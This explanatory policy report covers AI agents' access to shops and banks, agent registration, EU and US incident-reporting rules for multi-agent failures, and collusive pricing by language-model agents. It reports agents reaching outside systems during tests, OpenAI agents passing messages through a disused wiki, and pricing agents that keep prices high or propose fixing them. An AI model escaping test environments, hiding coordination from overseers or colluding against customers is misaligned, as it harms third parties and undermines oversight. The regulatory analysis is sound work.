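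The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because they go into secure storage. Muse's users now see a notice that using an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they agreed to as Amazon customers. Those conditions bind the customers, so a contract claim against Meta or Perplexity would need more, such as proof that the company itself accepted the terms or induced its users to break them.

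The dispute also shows that honesty can put developers at a disadvantage, because Amazon would have blocked Perplexity's agent at once if it had identified itself. As long as a website can turn away every agent that identifies itself, developers have a strong reason to build agents that pass for people.

### Banks and unknown agents

Banks have a better reason than shops to refuse agents they can't identify, since a mistake can empty an account. In October, Hale (2026) reported that US banks had detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer accounts. In November, the press reported that UK banks were moving to block agents from accounts, a choice the FCA has left to them.

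If a customer gives an agent their bank password, the bank sees a correct login and perhaps some unusually fast clicking. Blocking everything that looks automated would stop some thieves, but also customers with poor eyesight who rely on software to pay bills.

Europe faced a similar problem before language models, when budgeting and payment apps logged in to bank accounts with customers' passwords. The EU's 2015 payment services directive, which the UK copied into its own law, settled it by requiring a payment company to obtain authorisation and to identify itself to the bank each time it starts a payment. In return, the bank must give the company access to the account if the customer agrees, even without a contract between the two companies, and may refuse only for well-documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access.

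That bargain would suit the purchasing agent. The software firm, or a payment company it works with, would identify itself to the bank, and the bank could not turn the agent away just because it competes with the bank's own products. The directive covers payment accounts and has no equivalent for shops, so it would not have helped Perplexity at Amazon. Extending it to all shops would go too far, because a small retailer should be free to keep agents off its website. The argument for extending it is stronger for the few marketplaces that customers can hardly avoid, particularly those that run their own agents.

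### Registration and certification

Registration would record who is responsible for an agent, while certification would have someone vouch for how the agent works. Besides helping to trace mistakes, registration can help enforce limits on each buyer. Suppose a marketplace responds to the umbrella shortage by letting each buyer reserve at most 500 umbrellas. A retailer could evade the cap by running 20 copies of its agent, unless the marketplace can see that all 20 belong to the same company.

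Registration could be cheap. Websites can already get basic security certificates automatically and for free, and a register of companies that run agents could work in a similar way. Certification is more expensive. Suppose an assessor needs ten days at €1,000 a day. The €10,000 bill comes to 50 cents per customer for a firm with 20,000 customers and €500 per customer for a firm with 20. A small firm that changes its agent every month could not afford a new assessment each time, and without one the certificate would soon no longer match the agent. Chan and colleagues similarly note that claims about an agent's behaviour may become outdated the longer it runs.

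Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, an American company, certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite research that found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and TRUSTe had little reason to refuse paying customers. Certificates for agents should therefore cover only facts that an outsider can test, such as which tools an agent can reach or whether payments need a person's approval. They should not certify that an agent is "safe", because no one can currently verify that.

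Privacy is a stronger objection to general registration than cost. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. In the Perplexity case, the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, argued that journalists and researchers need automated tools and that liability would discourage their work. A reporter using an agent to check whether a shop charges different customers different prices can hardly announce the check in advance. Reading public pages should not require registration, and for most purchases a shop needs to know only that a verified person or company is responsible for the order.

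Criminals will not register their agents, and they can disguise an agent as an ordinary browser. Identification still helps where a company can refuse everyone who lacks it, as a bank can on a connection built only for software. On a public website, a visitor without an identifier may be a person or a disguised agent. To exclude the agents reliably, the website would have to make every person prove that they are human, which would reduce privacy for millions of honest customers to stop a much smaller number of thieves.

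Websites can instead reward agents for identifying themselves. Chan and colleagues describe agent channels, which are separate ways for software to access a site and could offer faster access and higher limits than the pages people use. If a malicious message began to spread from agent to agent, the website could close its agent channel and keep serving people. In early 2025 they warned that websites might have limited time to make such channels attractive, while agents still struggled with pages designed for people. Agents such as Muse and the one in Comet now shop on those pages, so a separate channel has to offer them something better than the pages do.

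## How are incidents involving several agents reported and investigated?

The EU AI Act requires each company to report serious incidents involving its own system or model, but it has no procedure for investigating a failure that several companies' agents caused together. Providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities, probably from December 2027. Providers of the most advanced models already report to the AI Office. In 2026, models from three laboratories reached other organisations' real systems during tests. In the best-known cases involving OpenAI, outsiders disclosed the incidents before the company did.

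### Two places to report

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
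- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider or deployer learns of the incident. If the facts are still unclear by then, the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

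Model providers report under Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk and says "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns that phrase into days for the laboratories that signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists the limits, which mostly match those in Article 73:

| What happened | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
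|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", harming people in several countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A laboratory must also send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

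The Code can cover incidents that Article 73 doesn't, because the Code's reporting duty doesn't depend on an agent's risk class. If hospitals' purchasing agents caused a shortage of medicine and a patient died, no system provider would have to report the death under Article 73, since hospital purchasing is not a high-risk use. Under the Code, the AI laboratory whose model ran those agents might have to report the death within ten days, but it would first have to find out that its model was involved.

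### What counts as serious

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* makes breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One example in the guidance is a recruitment system that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity or gender, so the software firm would have to report the hiring agent for doing that. A single unfair rejection probably wouldn't be reportable.

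Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Money lost in a bad deal doesn't obviously count. The purchasing agent isn't high-risk in any case, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report about the retailer's 400 surplus umbrellas.

The draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A shop that uses an AI hiring agent from a firm that has gone out of business could have to write the report itself.

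After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft mentions software updates and changes to log files as examples. Preserving evidence is harder with an agent than with most products, because an agent keeps rewriting its memory as it works. The software firm should save a complete copy of the hiring agent, including its memory and permissions, before it fixes anything. If another company's agent was involved, that company may not know about the incident and may continue to overwrite its evidence.

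### When the duty starts

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft left some examples blank, and the Commission does not seem to have published a final version.

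Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, whose duties the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. On the most natural reading, nobody has to file a report under Article 73 before then, although a widely used online edition of the Act still gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, so for now the only mandatory incident reports under the Act go to the AI Office.

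### One failure, two sets of logs

Suppose the hiring agent asks another firm's agent to check references. That agent cannot reach many employers abroad and truthfully reports "no reply". The hiring agent's model treats a missing reference as a bad sign and lowers the applicant's rank. Over three months, hardly any immigrants get an interview.

Each company sees only part of the incident. The checker's provider sees only correct answers, because its agent never learns the rankings. The software firm sees the rankings, but its log may show only "no reply" next to some of the names. The retailer knows whom it interviewed, but only for its own warehouse. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that after an incident at a supplier, the supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the deployer still has to document what happened in the deployer's environment.

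Nugteren shows that the reporting rules split this information further. If the laboratory's model tends to treat missing information as bad news in general, that finding should go to the AI Office, while the software firm's report goes to a national authority. Each company reports only what its own logs contain. If the hiring agent is used in 12 countries, 12 national authorities may be involved.

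Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, are only partly right to object that the Commission's draft assumes a single system is to blame. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it, and the cause can be indirect. Both agents in the reference case meet this test, so each can have a causal link to the harm. The immigrants would have had their interviews if either the checker had given a clearer answer or the hiring agent had used a fairer rule.

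The draft guidance's test for causation can fail when many agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose 50 agents reserve so much of a medicine that it runs out, and it would have run out with any 49 of them. Under the test, no single agent caused the shortage, because it would have happened without that agent. The Commission could fix this in the final guidance by asking whether an agent contributed materially to a harm that similar agents produced together. Providers would still need a way to learn what the other agents had done.

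Fernández Ashman and colleagues make a stronger objection about harm that accumulates. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocuous. No single task was clearly a reportable incident. The Code lets a laboratory group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, but this helps only if the laboratory has noticed that the incidents are related.

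### Finding the agent responsible

Even an investigator with all the logs may not be able to tell which agent went wrong. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. When the researchers had language models look for both, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

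The experts also found it difficult. According to Nugteren, they needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be cases on which careful people would also disagree.

Later methods have improved on these results. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at a given step. On the same collection of failures, this method found the decisive step in about 47% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from systems people designed. Current models may do better. At those rates, software can suggest where an investigator should look first, but a regulator shouldn't fine a company based on its answer.

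Failures between companies are probably harder to attribute. The agents in these experiments worked together on one task, and everyone could agree that the answer was wrong. But in the umbrella purchase, the sales agent succeeded by selling 2,000 umbrellas and the purchasing agent stayed within its price limit, so an investigator would have to decide what should have happened before looking for the step that went wrong.

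### The incidents of 2026

The incidents that tested the reporting rules in 2026 came from the laboratories' own agents:

| Agents or models | Outside systems they reached | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform | Hugging Face, in July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, in the cases first disclosed | Anthropic, from 30 July |
| OpenAI | A disused German wiki for software developers | Outside researchers, on 4 September |
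| OpenAI | RubyGems, an online registry of software | Outside researchers, on 11 September |
| Google | Three companies | Google, on 18 September |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI came forward about a week later. With a verifiable agent identifier, Hugging Face might not have had to guess, although an agent that breaks into a system may not present one.

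This was also a multi-agent incident, even though one company ran all the agents. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes from technical details that OpenAI's case involved a group of model instances sharing what they had found, rather than one rogue agent. Küsters adds that detecting bad behaviour in one record is different from raising an alarm across millions.

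Anthropic's and Google's cases also happened during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that the company had disclosed by 9 September. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google's Gemini model treated the systems it entered as part of the test.

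OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. The wiki's ordinary records let outsiders investigate an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

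### Did OpenAI have to report?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about the RubyGems incident in May. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By then, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

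Euractiv and Soares both say EU rules required the report, but that depends on a threshold that Euractiv calls unclear. The researchers who revealed the incident said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' allegation. The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches may have applied if the researchers are right, but there may have been nothing to report if OpenAI is.

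Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web adds that nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki posts, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. An agent can therefore act in ways its developer never intended on someone else's website for two months without clearly triggering a duty to report.

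Lawyers also disagree about whether the reporting rules cover models that a laboratory has not yet released. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters thinks this probably puts the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Soares, the Commission's position is that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin with the main training run. It would be odd if a laboratory did not have to report a breach of another company's systems because the model responsible was not yet on the market, but the wording of Article 2(8) gives laboratories a serious argument for that reading.

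In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Its questions included how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reliable incident reports would already have given the Commission the first two answers. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, though Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

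### Reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

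- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

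The Hugging Face breach probably meets none of the first three definitions because it injured nobody and there is no sign of damage on that scale. The fourth requires no actual harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and whether it applies would depend on what the models did to evade OpenAI's controls. The EU's Code fits the case better because it names serious cybersecurity breaches.

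California handles reports from outsiders better. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so researchers like those who found the wiki posts would have an official place to send their evidence. The incident would still have to meet one of the four definitions.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours. Both state laws concern the companies that develop the largest models. Neither would require the software firm or the retailer to report a discriminatory hiring agent, though American employment law could still apply to the agent.

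Much also depends on how companies interpret their own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits misleading statements about complying with it. Fortune (2026) describes a complaint by a watchdog, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading but admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company has similar room for interpretation when it decides for itself whether an event meets a reporting threshold.

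### How a joint investigation could work

Nugteren proposes that the AI Office develop rules for investigations that involve several providers. The rules would specify when a joint investigation is warranted, the minimum information providers must share, and the AI Office's role when an incident crosses borders. Nugteren would test the rules in voluntary pilots before making them a standard.

In the reference case, an investigation could go like this:

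1. The authority tells both firms to preserve their logs and save copies of their agents.
2. It matches the two logs through the identifier that Agent2Agent gives each task.
3. It reruns a sample of applications in a test environment and changes one thing at a time, for example by replacing "no reply" with "employer not contacted".
4. It gives each firm the findings it needs to correct its own agent, without revealing the other's instructions or model.

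The third step matters most because it tests a cause directly instead of asking experts to infer it from logs. It requires the versions of both agents that ran at the time. The authority would also have to repeat each test many times, as a provider should before release.

Firms with the most to hide have the least reason to join a voluntary pilot. A firm may also fear that an applicant will use the evidence it provides in court. Air accident investigators face the same problem and work under rules that separate finding the cause from assigning blame. AI investigations could do the same, provided that people who were harmed can still get the evidence they need through the courts.

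Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how members use this agreement were unclear. The agreement concerns national security and public safety, so it wouldn't help two small firms find out why immigrants weren't getting interviews.

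### Reports from outsiders and near misses

Nugteren wants researchers, users and civil society groups to be able to report suspected multi-agent incidents, as do Fernández Ashman and colleagues. The OpenAI cases are strong evidence for allowing outside reports, since the victim or independent researchers made each case public before OpenAI did. Outsiders may also see patterns that no provider can. For example, an immigrants' association could hear the same story from applicants at 20 companies long before any one of those companies noticed.

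Article 85 of the AI Act already lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement. But outsiders may see something strange without knowing whether it broke a rule. The researchers who found the wiki posts, for example, could describe what the agents had done without knowing which duty, if any, OpenAI had breached. A simple form for submitting evidence would suit them better, and the authority could work out the legal position afterwards. The authority would need staff to filter out mistaken reports, which is why Nugteren asks for "substantiated notifications".

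The rules could also cover near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. The AI Act counts only actual harm. A practical rule for agents would require a company to report whenever its agent enters or changes an outside system without authorisation, even if the agent does no damage. That would cover the wiki incident, and the company would not have to judge how serious the harm was before deciding whether to report. To keep the number of reports manageable, the rule could exclude attempts that the outside system refused.

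### Who should receive the reports?

A single receiving authority would make it easier to connect two reports about the same event. In the EU, both lines of reporting already lead to the Commission. Article 73(11) of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, and the AI Office, which receives the reports on models, is part of the Commission. But the Act does not require anyone to compare the reports. Adding a shared reference number and a field for the other agents involved would be an easy first step.

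The Commission's draft notes that one event may also require a report under data-protection or cybersecurity law. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For most incidents involving critical infrastructure or banks, the draft leaves reporting to the laws for those sectors and requires reports under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports, but if several agents together cut off a city's electricity, the report might never reach an AI specialist.

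Under the UK's November 2026 plan for investigating agent incidents in essential services, investigators start from the service that failed. This suits multi-agent failures, because they can work backwards from the harm without first knowing which agent caused it or whether the law classes that agent as high-risk. If the plan covers hospitals, an inquiry into a medicine shortage could examine all 50 purchasing agents at once. Investigators would need logs from the companies behind those agents, including companies abroad that have no contract with the hospital. The umbrella shortage would fall outside the plan because supplying umbrellas is not an essential service.

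## Is it illegal if pricing agents settle on high prices without being told to?

It usually isn't illegal, because cartel law in the EU, the UK and the US generally requires an agreement between competitors, or some contact that takes its place. If each supplier's sales agent learns on its own that cutting prices is unprofitable, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, although nobody has broken the law. Nobody would report an incident either, because every agent is doing what its owner wanted. In experiments, language models have often kept prices high in this way, but the results vary a lot with the model, the number of sellers and the information each agent receives.

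### How prices stay high without a message

Suppose suppliers A and B sell similar umbrellas, which cost them €4 each. Every week 1,000 shoppers see both prices and buy one umbrella or none. The cheaper supplier sells more, but some shoppers prefer the other's design. If A charges *a* euros and B charges *b*, A's share of the shoppers is e^(8−*a*) / (e^(8−*a*) + e^(8−*b*) + 1), where the 1 represents buying nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses this market in its experiments, but we have multiplied every price by four.

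| Prices | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €5.89 | €891 | €891 |
| Both charge €7.70 | €1,350 | €1,350 |
| A charges €6.65, B charges €7.70 | €1,647 | €805 |

The competitive price is €5.89, because at that point neither supplier can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both companies would choose the joint-profit price, €7.70. About 730 shoppers buy an umbrella at that price, compared with about 943 at the competitive price.

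If the suppliers competed only once, the €7.70 price would not last, since A could earn €297 more by cutting its price to €6.65. But they compete every week. Suppose B's agent responds to any cut by charging €5.89 from then on, and A has to follow. A then gains €297 in the first week and loses €459 in every later week. The cut would be profitable only if a euro next week were worth less than about 39 cents to A today, which is (1,647 − 1,350) / (1,647 − 891). If A's agent would respond to a cut in the same way, neither supplier has a reason to cut first. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can read the other supplier's price on that supplier's website.

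### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software would discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a table rating each possible price, given what both sellers last charged. The program usually picks the highest-rated price, sometimes tries one at random, and adjusts the rating after seeing the profit. In 1,000 sessions for each set-up, the programs typically settled somewhat below the joint-profit price but well above the competitive one. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

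The punishments matter because high prices can also be a mistake. A program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more, and its owner would probably replace it. The experiment's main weakness was that the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would last more than 11 years.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, and the agents did not know that their competitor was software. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. One version of the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered, and another pointed out that a lower price could increase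 sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly level.

The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars from another session. Prices then rose substantially. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

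### Tests that found less collusion

Real competitors rarely use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents one feature at a time, mostly using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profit, while short-sighted ones focused on present profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
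|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A patient language model facing a Q-learning program also stayed near the competitive price. These figures suggest that ordinary differences between agents offer some protection against high prices, but the protection was weaker with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above it when one agent was short-sighted and 42% above it when one had less data. Each of these results comes from only five runs.

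Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four sellers using the cheapest current models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because in 14 of 20 runs prices drifted so far above the level that would maximize the sellers' joint profit that many customers stopped buying. When each seller used a different model, half of the runs ended with profits near the competitive level. But two Gemini agents and two Claude agents together captured 92%, more than either model did alone, so mixing models does not reliably bring prices down.

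Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most older learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price each round. When they saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

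Simulated customers don't look for another shop or complain, so these experiments can't establish how often agents collude in practice. The best field evidence is the study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, the source of the 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose where both stations had adopted the software, but not where only one had. If the software merely helped a station set better prices, a lone adopter should have benefited too. The study is good evidence that algorithms can weaken competition, but it concerns software that predates language models, and nobody has yet published comparable evidence on agents.

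### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU and UK law prohibit anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even without a definite agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit cannot proceed if it alleges only parallel conduct.

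The law has good reason to let sellers respond to their rivals' prices. A petrol station owner who checks the price across the road before changing their own is acting sensibly, and a court could hardly order the owner to stop looking. The same reasoning protects two suppliers whose agents each learned to keep the price at €7.70. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, notes that there is no consensus on whether existing US antitrust law can address collusion that algorithms develop by themselves.

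The legal position changes if something besides the market connects the suppliers, such as a shared pricing tool that uses A's confidential sales figures to recommend B's prices. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), an article for businesses, explains that UK law can treat such an indirect exchange as illegal even if the suppliers never speak to each other. The US federal antitrust agencies took a similar view in a case about hotel prices, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Pricing algorithms and competition law in the UK and beyond*. Using the same product is not enough by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs in that case no longer claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other or that the software pooled their confidential data.

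The easiest case is a common instruction that the suppliers agreed on. In 2016 the CMA found that two sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used software to carry out the agreement. The instruction can also come from the software's maker. In *Eturas*, decided the same year, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies took part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message and did not object. If a software firm told umbrella suppliers that its sales agents would no longer undercut other customers' agents, suppliers that knew of this and kept using the agents without objecting would be in a similar position.

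Two suppliers might also buy different agents that happen to run on the same model. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* analyses mathematically what happens if a shared model is regularly retrained on sellers' results. If its recommendations are consistent enough, prices can end up above the competitive level, even though the companies only wanted a reliable product. This would probably count as independent pricing if there were no common plan or exchange of confidential information. Retraining the model on the suppliers' private sales data would make the arrangement look more like an illegal exchange.

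Agents that can message each other raise a different problem. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers could use a chat channel, and one agent proposed "all asks at 63 next cycle" with no undercutting. Managers who exchanged that message would have formed a cartel. Courts have not settled whether a company joins a cartel when its software agrees to fix prices without any employee's knowledge, but contract law already treats a program's messages as those of its user. It would be strange if a supplier could enforce a sale its agent had negotiated but disown price-fixing from the same conversation.

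### RealPage, AB 325 and the UK guidance

In the most important American case, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024 for using confidential data from competing landlords. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' non-public data to work out current rents, and any such data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also change features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices.

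Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for restricting what competitors share. But in their experiment, the agent with less data could not see its rival's past prices, while the settlement concerns non-public information. A similar order would not affect two sales agents that read each other's prices on public websites.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the prices it recommends. The definition is not limited to confidential data, so it could cover a sales agent that many suppliers use and that reads public prices. But the law does not prohibit two agents from independently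 learning to charge €7.70, because that involves neither conspiracy nor coercion.

AB 325's procedural change may have more effect. When plaintiffs file a case under California's antitrust law, they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They only have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. More tenants and shoppers will therefore be able to demand companies' internal documents and software records, which may reveal a common instruction that no outsider could have seen.

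In the UK, businesses are responsible for what their AI agents do under the CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. That principle determines who is responsible when an agent breaks the law, but it doesn't make lawful parallel pricing illegal. On cartels, the CMA advises companies in its March article to keep rivals' confidential information out of their pricing, test how their agents respond to different wording and consider instructing them not to collude.

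In the UK, the CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy harm from coordination without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023. Such an investigation looks at the whole market, so it is better suited than a cartel case to dealing with the umbrella suppliers. But it is slow, and it aims to fix the market rather than punish anyone.

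### Testing agents before use

A regulator or software firm could place a sales agent in a simulated market with known costs and compare its prices with the competitive level. It could also make a rival cut its price for one week and watch how the agent responds. An agent that retaliates would drop its own price, keep it low after the rival raises its price again, and later return to €7.70.

But a test for retaliation would miss some agents. After the first 30 rounds of Lee's experiment, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Prices often stayed high anyway because the agents had largely stopped changing them. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who has studied whether banning threats would keep prices fair, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure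 out what to rule out".

Comparing price levels is more reliable, provided the test covers the agent as the company will use it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must examine more than the model and the prompt, since the way an agent receives information can determine whether prices stay high. The test also needs a variety of rivals, because the same model behaves differently with different rivals. Reading the agent's explanations would not be enough. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found that the one whose reasoning most closely matched how it set prices still priced above the competitive level.

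It is also unclear whether telling an agent not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents not to, the agents lowered their prices almost to cost, about 29% below the competitive level. According to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI* (2026), where companies chose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A supplier would have little reason to keep an instruction that wiped out its profit, and an authority would struggle to check that the instruction was still there.

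### Liability for foreseeable results

Another proposal is to hold a company liable if it could have foreseen that its agent would keep prices high. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." After so many published experiments, a supplier that lets an agent set prices without testing it can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen high prices.

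It is hard to say what the supplier did wrong. If a human manager may lawfully watch a competitor and keep the price at €7.70, a rule that punishes software for the same price would mostly encourage companies to have a person set prices again. It might also punish the wrong supplier. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more customers. A narrower duty would be easier to defend. A company would have to test its pricing agent, keep the results, and change the agent if the tests showed prices well above the competitive level. It would then be liable for ignoring a known risk rather than for the price itself.

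### Screening prices for signs of collusion

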